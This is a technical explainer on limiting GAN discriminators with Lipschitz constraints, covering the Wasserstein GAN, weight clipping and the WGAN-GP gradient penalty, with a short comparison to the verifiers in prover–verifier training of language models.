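# Lipschitz constraints, gradient penalties and spectral normalization: limiting the discriminator in GANs and the verifier in prover–verifier training

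## Generators, discriminators and what a Lipschitz limit means

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples, usually images. The discriminator receives real samples mixed with generated ones and scores each for how likely it is to be real. The generator learns about the data only through these scores, and it improves by changing its output to raise them. Other machine learning methods also use one model's scores to train another. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers for how much people would like them, and a verifier scores a solution to a mathematics problem for how likely it is to be correct. All three are judges, meaning learned scorers that train another model.

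A learner can improve only if its judge's scores show which changes would help. Suppose a generator produces blurry faces and the discriminator scores all of them at 0.0001, even the slightly sharper ones. The discriminator is right to reject them, but no small change to the generator raises the score, so training stalls. The opposite problem occurs when the score jumps from near 0 to near 1 after a few pixels change, which makes the generator's updates huge and erratic. Since 2017, researchers have tried to prevent both problems by limiting the judge, mostly with a Lipschitz constraint, which caps how fast the score can change as the sample changes. Weight clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalization impose this constraint exactly or approximately.

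### The GAN game

The method dates from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. Their discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability that $x$ came from the data. Both networks act on one quantity, which the discriminator tries to make large and the generator tries to make small:

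$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is highest when real samples score near 1, and the second is highest when generated samples score near 0. The generator can influence only the second term. Training alternates between $k$ updates of the discriminator and one of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, which requires the least computation.

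For a fixed generator it is possible to work out the best discriminator exactly. Write $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of generated samples. At each point $x$ the discriminator has to choose the value $D(x)$ that maximizes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ peaks at $y=a/(a+b)$, so the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

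An image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets a score of 0.75. An image equally common in both gets 0.5, and one that only the generator produces gets 0.

Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives the generator's task in another form. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with their average $m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{gen}})$. With the factors of one half that Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, also use, it is

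$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,m)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples from $p$. The JSD is zero when the two distributions coincide and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. Against the optimal discriminator the objective equals $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, which ranges from about −1.39 for a perfect generator to 0 for one whose distribution does not overlap the data's. When the generator is perfect, the optimal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the game converges to this point, assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the distribution $p_{\text{gen}}$. The proof does not cover real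 training, which updates the weights of a network.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" noted that the generator's gradient is weak early in training. The generated samples are plainly fake at that stage, so $D(G(z))$ is close to 0, where $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat. The paper proposed having the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same equilibrium and a much stronger gradient at the start. A discriminator usually produces an unbounded raw score $s$ and converts it into a probability $D=\sigma(s)$ with the logistic function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of $\log(1-\sigma(s))$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, and that of $\log\sigma(s)$ is $1-D$. For a fake with $D=0.001$, the first slope has size 0.001 and the second 0.999.

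Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) named this second version the non-saturating game. It also argued against limiting the discriminator's power, although most later research did limit it. According to the tutorial, GANs work because the discriminator estimates the ratio between the data's density and the generator's, and this estimate is right only when the discriminator is optimal. The discriminator can therefore be allowed to overpower the generator. If the gradient vanishes, the tutorial recommends a better loss, and if the gradient grows too large because the discriminator is overconfident, it recommends softening the labels used in training. Arjovsky and Bottou disagreed because they found that a better discriminator made the generator's updates worse, even with the new loss.

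### Why the slope of the judge matters

To see what the generator gets from the discriminator, follow one update. The generator has weights $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ moves the sample $x=G_\theta(z)$, and the movement of the sample changes the score. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two effects:

$$\nabla_\theta D(G_\theta(z)) = \left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x=G_\theta(z)}$$

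The first factor describes how the sample moves when the weights move, and it depends on the generator alone. The second is the input gradient, the derivative of the judge's score with respect to the sample. For an image, it holds one number per pixel and color channel, which gives how much the score would rise if that value went up slightly. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, writes the generator's update as the product of these two factors. Taking the logarithm of $D$ adds a factor of $1/D$, which changes the weight of each sample in the average but not the direction in which the sample should move, which comes entirely from the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible advantage in updating the generator only through this gradient, since a generator that has no direct access to the data cannot copy pieces of it into its weights.

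A discriminator can classify samples correctly and still give the generator almost no gradient. Suppose samples are single numbers, with real ones to the right of zero and a generated one at $x=-1$, and let the discriminator be $D(x)=\sigma(kx)$, where a larger $k$ means a sharper boundary. With $k=1$, the generated sample scores 0.27 and the slope there is 0.20. With $k=20$, the discriminator is correct with far more confidence, scoring the sample at about two in a billion, but the slope is only about 0.00000004. The non-saturating loss restores the gradient because it uses $\log D$, whose slope at the same point is 0.73 for $k=1$ and 20 for $k=20$. But the generator's step size then grows with the sharpness of the discriminator, and nothing in the game limits $k$.

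### Lipschitz constants and singular values

A Lipschitz constraint is a limit on exactly this sharpness. A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

where $\|x-y\|$ is the distance between the inputs. The smallest $K$ that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. For $f(x)=3x$ it is 3. The discriminator $\sigma(kx)$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is $k/4$, so its constant is 0.25 for $k=1$ and 5 for $k=20$. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because its slope increases without end.

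*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) states that a differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz if and only if its gradient has norm at most 1 everywhere. The same holds for any other bound $K$, with $K$ in place of 1. For example, the score $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2$ has gradient $(3,4)$ everywhere, with length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so its Lipschitz constant is 5. A step of length 1 in that direction, from the origin to $(0.6,\,0.8)$, raises the score by 5, and no other step of length 1 raises it more. Because of this equivalence, a method that penalizes the judge for large input gradients can stand in for a Lipschitz constraint. The two are not quite interchangeable in practice, because the constraint applies to all possible inputs, while a training program can compute the gradient only at the inputs it samples.

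A Lipschitz limit sets a maximum slope but no minimum. A judge that gives every sample the same score satisfies any limit, and its input gradient is zero everywhere. Whether a limited judge has a useful slope depends on the loss used to train it, and the Wasserstein GAN of 2017 changed the loss and the constraint together.

There is another way to control the constant, which works on the weights and needs no gradients at particular inputs. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. The largest singular value of $W$ is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector:

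$$\sigma_{\max}(W) = \max_{x\neq 0} \frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|}$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.5)$, so its largest singular value is 3. Dividing the matrix by 3 gives one that lengthens no vector. The individual entries are a poor guide to how much a matrix can stretch a vector. No entry of $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ exceeds 1, yet the matrix doubles the vector $(1,1)$, and larger matrices of ones stretch vectors even more.

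In a network of several layers, the stretches multiply. Three layers, each with a largest singular value of 2, give a Lipschitz constant of at most 8, provided the functions between the layers do not stretch anything. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not stretch anything. The true constant is often lower, because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most.

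### How researchers score the samples

Most of the evidence on these limits comes from images, and two measures of image quality recur. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Inception score, which passes generated images through Inception, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The score is high when the classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) as a more consistent measure than the Inception score. FID is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to Inception's internal features for real images and the other to those for generated images, so lower is better. Inception scores from different datasets are not comparable.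 For example, *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports low scores on a dataset of photographed numbers because ImageNet contains few such images.

### Provers, verifiers and text

A prover–verifier game also trains one network to judge another's output. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a trusted but weaker network, the verifier, is trained to answer yes-or-no problems correctly, while a stronger, untrusted network, the prover, sends it messages meant to produce a "yes" whatever the truth. The verifier should end up complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the right answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies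 the game to language models. The prover writes out a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and the verifier scores its correctness between 0 and 1. The verifier resembles a GAN's discriminator, but the distinction it learns, between correct and incorrect solutions, remains however skilled the prover becomes, whereas the distinction between real and generated samples disappears as the generator improves.

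The larger difference lies in how the judge's verdict reaches the learner. A generator of images can make a pixel slightly brighter. A language model writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, pointed out, a "slight change" to a token usually corresponds to no other token in the list. The chain rule breaks at that point. Yu and colleagues, and later Kirchner and colleagues, used reinforcement learning instead. In its basic form, the policy gradient, the model $p_\theta$ produces an output $x$, the judge returns a score $f(x)$, and the update makes outputs more probable in proportion to their scores:

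$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

This formula uses the judge's score but not the gradient of that score with respect to the judge's input. Suppose a model writes answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.4. The expected score is $0.4+0.5p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 0.5, the gap between the two scores. The score the judge would give a blend of A and B doesn't affect this derivative. In SeqGAN, the score is the discriminator's probability that a finished sequence is real. To credit a single token in the middle, SeqGAN completes the sequence several times from that point and averages the scores.

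*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) surveys both routes, which depend on the judge in different ways. When the gradient passes through the judge by the chain rule, the judge's squared Lipschitz constant bounds the variance of the estimate, so a smoother judge guarantees less noise. The policy gradient has no such bound. It equals the covariance between the scores and $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$. If all of a model's outputs get the same score, the gradient is zero, and if the scores vary widely, the gradient can too. The usual precaution is to normalize or clip the scores, which restricts their range but not the judge's slope.

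Researchers first limited discriminators because generators are trained using the discriminator's gradient. A prover that writes text receives only scores from its verifier, not gradients, so it is an open question whether limiting the verifier helps at all.

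## 2014 to early 2017: vanishing gradients and the Wasserstein GAN

According to the 2014 theory of GANs, the generator reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence only when the discriminator is optimal. But Arjovsky and Bottou found that a better discriminator made the generator's updates worse, and their 2017 paper traced this to the geometry of the real and generated data distributions. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed a discriminator with a limited slope, which they could train as far as they liked.

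### Perfect discriminators

A color image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the outputs of a standard generator network lie on a collection of surfaces (manifolds), none of which has more dimensions than the noise vector. If the generator makes images from 100 random numbers, these surfaces have at most 100 dimensions, so they have no volume in the image space, just as a line has no area. Real images probably lie close to a low-dimensional surface too, since almost all random arrangements of pixels look like static.

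If the two surfaces do not touch, a perfect discriminator is easy to construct. Let $\delta$ be the shortest distance between them, and let $D$ be a smooth function that equals 1 within $\delta/3$ of the real surface and 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated one. This discriminator makes no mistakes, and because it is constant around every sample, its input gradient at every sample is zero.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator with zero gradient almost everywhere on both surfaces exists even if the surfaces cross, provided that they do not "perfectly align". For example, two lines in a plane usually meet at one point, and a random sample from either line has zero probability of landing exactly there. Roughly, surfaces perfectly align if they run along each other or touch at a tangent, and a random shift, however small, removes any such alignment with probability one. Without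 perfect alignment, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals $\log 2$, its maximum, even if the surfaces are extremely close together, so the generator's images could look excellent without lowering it.

Any smooth discriminator that scores a sample at exactly 0 has zero gradient there, not just this construction, because 0 is the lowest score a discriminator can give. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) still describes much the same problem, in which the discriminator's score changes steeply at the boundary between the two distributions but is nearly flat around the generated samples.

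### How fast the gradient vanishes

A trained network only approximates the perfect discriminator $D^*$. Suppose that its score and its input gradient together differ from those of $D^*$ by less than $\varepsilon$ at every point. Let $M$ be a bound on how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights (formally, on the root mean square size of the first factor in the chain rule). Arjovsky and Bottou proved that under the original loss

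$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < \frac{M\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The proof uses the slope of $\log(1-D)$, which has the size of the discriminator's input gradient divided by $1-D$. At a generated sample, the perfect discriminator has a score and a gradient of 0. The approximate one therefore has a gradient smaller than $\varepsilon$ and a value of $1-D$ greater than $1-\varepsilon$, and the generator's response multiplies the result by at most $M$. With $M=10$, the generator's gradient is smaller than $0.1/0.99\approx0.101$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and smaller than $0.01/0.999\approx0.010$ when $\varepsilon=0.001$, so making the discriminator ten times more accurate lowers the bound about tenfold.

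To check this on real networks, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a convolutional GAN that was then a common baseline, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in under 50 updates, and its error quickly fell to zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already very good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by a factor of up to 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator updates. Anyone using this loss therefore had to train the discriminator long enough for its scores to be informative, but stop before the gradient disappeared.

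### The non-saturating loss

Most GANs already used the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, whose gradient doesn't vanish in this way. Arjovsky and Bottou proved two results about it. The first assumes that both distributions have densities and that the discriminator is optimal. An update of the generator then follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}})$$

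In this direction, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is very high for a generator that produces samples unlike any in the data, but low for one that leaves out part of the data. This would explain why GANs often made sharp images with little variety. The minus sign troubled Arjovsky and Bottou more, because it seemed to push the two distributions apart. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two terms combine into $2\,\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12p_{\text{data}}+\tfrac12p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$. This is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide, so the minus sign does no harm. The combined divergence is still low when the generator leaves out part of the data.

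The second result concerns a nearly perfect but slightly noisy discriminator. The gradient of $-\log D$ with respect to the input is the gradient of $D$ divided by $D$, with the sign reversed. Near a generated sample, $D$ and its gradient should both be zero, so any nonzero values are errors. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, each coordinate of the update is a ratio of two Gaussians, which has a Cauchy distribution. Its variance is infinite, and averaging over more samples does not make the update less erratic.

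Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledged that independent errors are too strong an assumption, so they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with this loss. As the discriminator trained, the generator's gradient grew rapidly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with these gradients made its images noticeably worse. These measurements are better evidence of instability than the theorem because they do not depend on the errors being independent.

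The same paper proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads both distributions out until they overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* instead replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a distance that is useful even when the distributions don't overlap.

### Two parallel lines

The Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth. Moving an amount $m$ of probability over a distance $d$ costs $m\cdot d$, and the distance between the distributions is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

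$$W_1(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}}) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which pairs real samples $x$ with generated samples $y$ and must account for all the probability in both distributions. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value that any plan can reach or approach.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared this distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a simple example. Real samples are points $(0,z)$ that form a vertical line in the plane, with $z$ uniform between 0 and 1. The generator has one weight, $\theta$, and produces the points $(\theta,z)$, which form a parallel line. When $\theta=0.5$, the optimal plan moves every point sideways by 0.5, so $W_1=0.5$, and when $\theta=0.1$, $W_1=0.1$. The distance shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is 1.

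The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not shrink as the lines get closer. At every point on the line of real data, the data has twice the density of the average of the two distributions, because half of the average's probability lies on the generated line. The same ratio holds for the generated distribution at every generated point, so the divergence is $\log 2\approx0.693$ at a separation of 0.5 and also at 0.1. It drops to zero only when $\theta$ is exactly 0. Its slope is zero at every other $\theta$, which gives the generator no direction to move in.

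Arjovsky and colleagues proved that $W_1$ has this advantage whenever the generator is a standard neural network. It is then a continuous function of the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such guarantee, as the example of the parallel lines shows.

The parallel-lines example is a poor guide to whether ordinary GANs can learn. When Fedus, Rosca and colleagues ran it with the non-saturating loss in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the generated line moved onto the real one. They argued that the criticism applies only to the original loss, because the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$, amplifies small differences in the discriminator's output even where the discriminator is almost flat. Too much discriminator training did harm GANs in their tests with data on a line in a higher-dimensional space, where 100 discriminator updates per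 generator update gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10.

### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

It is impractical to search all transport plans between two distributions of images. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem about optimal transport, replaces the search over plans with a search over functions:

$$W_1(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}}) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(y)]$$

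Here $\|f\|_L\le1$ means that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, and $\sup$ denotes the highest value that such functions can reach or approach. Arjovsky and colleagues called $f$ a critic. It scores samples as a discriminator does, but its scores can be any real numbers. The best critic makes the average score of real samples exceed that of generated samples by as much as the constraint allows.

One half of the theorem has a short proof, which also shows where the 1-Lipschitz condition comes from. Take any transport plan $\gamma$. Its $x$ values follow the data and its $y$ values follow the generator, so

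$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{gen}}}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[f(x)-f(y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\|x-y\|$$

The inequality holds because a 1-Lipschitz function cannot change by more than the distance between its inputs. The gap in average scores therefore cannot exceed the average distance that any transport plan moves mass, including the smallest such average, $W_1$. The harder half of the theorem shows that some critic achieves a gap equal to $W_1$. Without the Lipschitz condition there would be no maximum, since doubling every score would double the gap. With a limit of $K$ in place of 1, the maximum is $K\cdot W_1$.

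For the parallel lines with $\theta>0$, the critic $f(x_1,x_2)=-x_1$ is optimal. It scores every real point 0 and every generated point $-\theta$, so the gap equals $W_1$. Its gradient has norm 1 everywhere, whether the lines are 0.5 or 0.1 apart.

This is why more training does not make the critic useless. At the maximum, the inequality above becomes an equality for the pairs in the optimal transport plan, so the critic's score must rise by the full distance $\|x-y\|$ from a generated sample to its real partner. Because the critic's slope cannot exceed 1, its score must rise at slope 1 along the whole line between them. An unconstrained discriminator can separate the same two samples with an output that jumps steeply halfway between them and is flat on either side.

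Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, for an optimal critic $f$,

$$\nabla_\theta W_1(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla_\theta f(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

wherever both sides exist. As the critic improves, the generator's update comes closer to the true gradient of $W_1$. Under the original GAN loss, a better discriminator also gives a more accurate gradient, but it is the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for separate surfaces. Shannon and colleagues drew the same conclusion for a whole family of divergences: if a strong critic gives a weak gradient, the divergence is at fault. In a test on two one-dimensional Gaussians, Arjovsky and colleagues trained both kinds of judge to optimality. The discriminator became flat over most of the line, while the critic became nearly straight, with a clear slope throughout.

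A Lipschitz limit can also help with other losses. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (Pinto and Birmpa, 2026) analyzes discriminators that maximize an objective based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence under a Lipschitz limit $L$. That divergence is infinite when the data has probability where the generator has none, but the limited version stays finite because $L$ bounds how much the discriminator's scores can differ between neighboring real and generated points. As $L$ grows, the best discriminator approaches the unconstrained one. Pinto and Birmpa suggest starting with a tight limit and relaxing it as the generator improves, although their theorems do not show that this schedule would be efficient.

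### The algorithm

The critic in the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) is a neural network $f_w$, an ordinary discriminator without the final logistic function. Weight clipping keeps every weight $w$ between −0.01 and 0.01. For any given architecture, this guarantees that the critic is $K$-Lipschitz for some fixed $K$, though not that $K$ is 1. The largest singular value of a matrix with 0.01 in every position is 1 if the matrix is 100 by 100, but 10 if it is 1,000 by 1,000. In *Wasserstein GAN*, a blog post on the paper, Irpan (2017) explains that there is no need to know $K$, because it multiplies the generator's gradient by a constant, which the choice of learning rate can absorb.

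Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 real images and generate 64 images from random noise.
2. Subtract the critic's average score on the generated images from its average score on the real ones, and adjust the critic's weights to increase this difference.
3. Clip the critic's weights. Any weight above 0.01 becomes 0.01, and any weight below −0.01 becomes −0.01.
4. Return to step 1 until the critic has had five updates.
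5. Generate 64 new images, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the critic's average score on them.

The losses contain no logarithms. Both networks use a learning rate of 0.00005 and the RMSProp optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight. Arjovsky and colleagues had also tried Adam, an optimizer that adds momentum by carrying part of each update into the next. Training sometimes became unstable when they used momentum on the critic or high learning rates. They suspected that momentum works badly because the critic's loss changes whenever the generator does.

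Five updates do not guarantee an optimal critic, particularly early in training. Arjovsky and colleagues' released code gives the critic 100 updates instead of five before each of the first 25 generator updates and before every 500th one. The accompanying notes say that the paper omitted these extra updates by mistake and that they should make little difference to performance.

### Bedroom images

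Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on LSUN-Bedrooms, a collection of photographs of bedrooms, at 64 by 64 pixels. They compared it with a standard GAN trained with the non-saturating loss. Both methods used a DCGAN network as the judge, and each trained three different generators:

| Generator | Standard GAN | WGAN |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | High-quality images | High-quality images |
| DCGAN without batch normalization and with far fewer weights | Failed to learn | Produced recognizable images |
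| Four fully connected layers of 512 units | Poor images with little variety | Better images, though worse than with a DCGAN generator |

Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch, was then a common aid to stable training. The WGAN needed it less and worked with generators that usually did badly in GANs, but it had no clear advantage with the standard design. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, in any WGAN experiment. They argued that an optimal critic makes it impossible, because mode collapse occurs when the generator concentrates on whatever a fixed discriminator scores highest, and an up-to-date critic would lower the score of an image that appeared too often. The paper made all these comparisons by eye, using sheets of images from one dataset, and gave no numerical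 measure of image quality.

The other main claim was that the WGAN's loss shows how well training is going. The gap between the critic's average scores on real and generated images should estimate $W_1$, up to the unknown factor $K$. With the DCGAN and fully connected generators, the estimate fell as the images improved. In a run that failed because of high learning rates, neither the estimate nor the images changed. In standard GANs, the estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum of 0.69, or even rose, while the images improved. Until then, researchers had to keep looking at samples to tell whether a GAN was learning, so a loss that tracked image quality would save them considerable work.

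An independent reimplementation on handwritten digits, *tf wgan*, confirmed that lower losses went with better images. Its author was less convinced that WGANs tolerate architecture changes. Adding batch normalization to the critic's first layer gave very bad results, though the same change did no harm in a standard GAN.

A loss that tracks image quality need not be an accurate estimate of the distance. Arjovsky and colleagues warned against comparing losses between different critics, since $K$ depends on the architecture, and said they could not tell how close their estimate was to the true value. *On the approximation of posterior laws in compound loss models* (2026) points out that restricting the critic to a family of neural networks can make the maximum smaller than $W_1$. Estimating $W_1$ from samples adds further error, and according to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*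 (2026), these estimates converge exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions increases. Later tests found that working WGANs do not estimate the distance.

Arjovsky and colleagues called their own method of weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping interval is wide, the weights can take a long time to reach its edges, which makes it harder to train the critic to optimality. If it is narrow, the gradient can vanish as it passes back through many layers. Ten layers that each halve the gradient leave less than a thousandth of it. Irpan relayed early reports from users that narrow intervals trained more reliably, while wide ones sometimes failed but were faster when they worked. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried variants such as confining the weights to a sphere, but these made little difference. They kept clipping because it was simple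 and already worked well, and invited others to improve on it. Later in 2017, Gulrajani, Arjovsky and others showed experimentally how clipping affects a critic and replaced it with a penalty on the critic's input gradient.

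## 2017: penalizing the critic's gradient instead of clipping its weights

Weight clipping limits the critic's slope indirectly, by limiting the size of its weights. Gulrajani and colleagues showed that clipping keeps critics from learning good functions and makes deep critics hard to train. Their alternative, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), is still in use. *CANMentor* (2026) uses it to detect intrusions in vehicle networks, and *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) uses it instead of clipping for a problem in statistics.

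### What clipping does to a critic

Gulrajani and colleagues first trained critics on two-dimensional toy datasets, where the critic's score can be drawn as a map. They used real data plus Gaussian noise as fixed "generated" samples and trained each critic to its optimum. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the data's shape, while critics trained with the gradient penalty followed it closely.

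Most of the clipped weights ended up at one of the two ends of the allowed interval, because the critic's loss rewards steepness. For example, a single linear unit with score $w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$ has a slope equal to the length of its weight vector. If no weight can exceed $c$ in size, the slope is at most $c\sqrt n$, and it reaches this maximum only when every weight is $c$ or $-c$. With $c=0.01$ and 100 inputs, the maximum slope is 0.1, while a unit that uses only one of its inputs has a slope of at most 0.01.

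Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). A clipped network reaches the maximum slope that clipping permits only if every weight after the first layer equals $c$ and every first-layer weight is $c$ or $-c$, with the same sign for all weights applied to the same input. An optimal critic must reach the maximum slope somewhere, because otherwise scaling up its scores would improve it. A clipped network can therefore almost never represent the optimal critic.

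Clipping also causes problems in deep critics. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a 12-layer generator and a 12-layer critic on points arranged in a spiral, with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At every limit, the gradient of the critic's loss either grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the layers, which did not happen with the gradient penalty. Batch normalization in the critic reduced these problems, but very deep clipped critics often failed even with it. Other limits on the weights, such as weight decay, had similar problems. Gulrajani and colleagues did not claim that these failures always occur, and clipped critics with batch normalization had already produced good bedroom images.

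### From matched pairs to a penalty

An optimal critic's score rises at slope 1 along the line from a generated sample to its real partner in the optimal transport plan. Gulrajani and colleagues proved that the critic's gradient on this line points at the partner. The slope toward the partner is the gradient's component in that direction, so that component is 1. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz critic has a length of at most 1, and its squared length is the sum of its squared components, so the components perpendicular to the line must be zero. The proof assumes that the critic is differentiable on the line and that the two samples are different points.

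This suggests training the critic to have a gradient of norm 1 on such lines. WGAN-GP does not compute the optimal plan, however. It pairs a real sample $x$ with a generated sample $\tilde x$ at random, draws a number $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes the point $\hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde x$ on the line between them. The critic minimizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

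The first two terms are the loss of the original WGAN. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda=10$ in all their experiments, so a gradient of norm 0.5 or 1.5 gives a penalty of $10\times0.5^2=2.5$.

The penalty discourages slopes above 1 but doesn't forbid them, so the critic exceeds 1 whenever doing so lowers its total loss. *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (Adler and Lunz, 2018) estimates by how much. Suppose the generator always produces the all-zero image and the critic is $f(x)=c\|x\|$, whose slope is $c$. If real images have an average norm of $m$, the loss is $-cm+\lambda(c-1)^2$, which is lowest at $c=1+m/(2\lambda)$. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, $m$ is about 27, so with $\lambda=10$ the best slope is about 2.35. Adler and Lunz recommended setting $\lambda$ close to $m$, which lowers the best slope to about 1.5.

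As a result, the critic overestimates the Wasserstein distance. In this example the true distance is 27, but the critic's loss at its optimum is about −45. Milne and Nachman (2021) proved in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* that, with a variant of the penalty that applies only to slopes above 1, the critic's optimal value always exceeds $W_1$ unless the two distributions coincide, and the excess shrinks no faster than $1/\lambda$. The value equals the cost of a different transport problem, in which the cost of moving mass through a place rises with the amount of mass passing through it.

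### One training step

WGAN-GP keeps the original WGAN's schedule of five critic updates for each generator update. On CIFAR-10, a critic update goes as follows:

1. Compute the original WGAN loss on 64 real and 64 generated images.
2. Blend each real image with a generated one, using a new random $\epsilon$ for each pair.
3. For each blend, compute the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the pixels, and measure its length.
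4. Average the squared differences between these lengths and 1, multiply by 10, and add the result to the loss.
5. Update the critic's weights to reduce the total, without clipping them.

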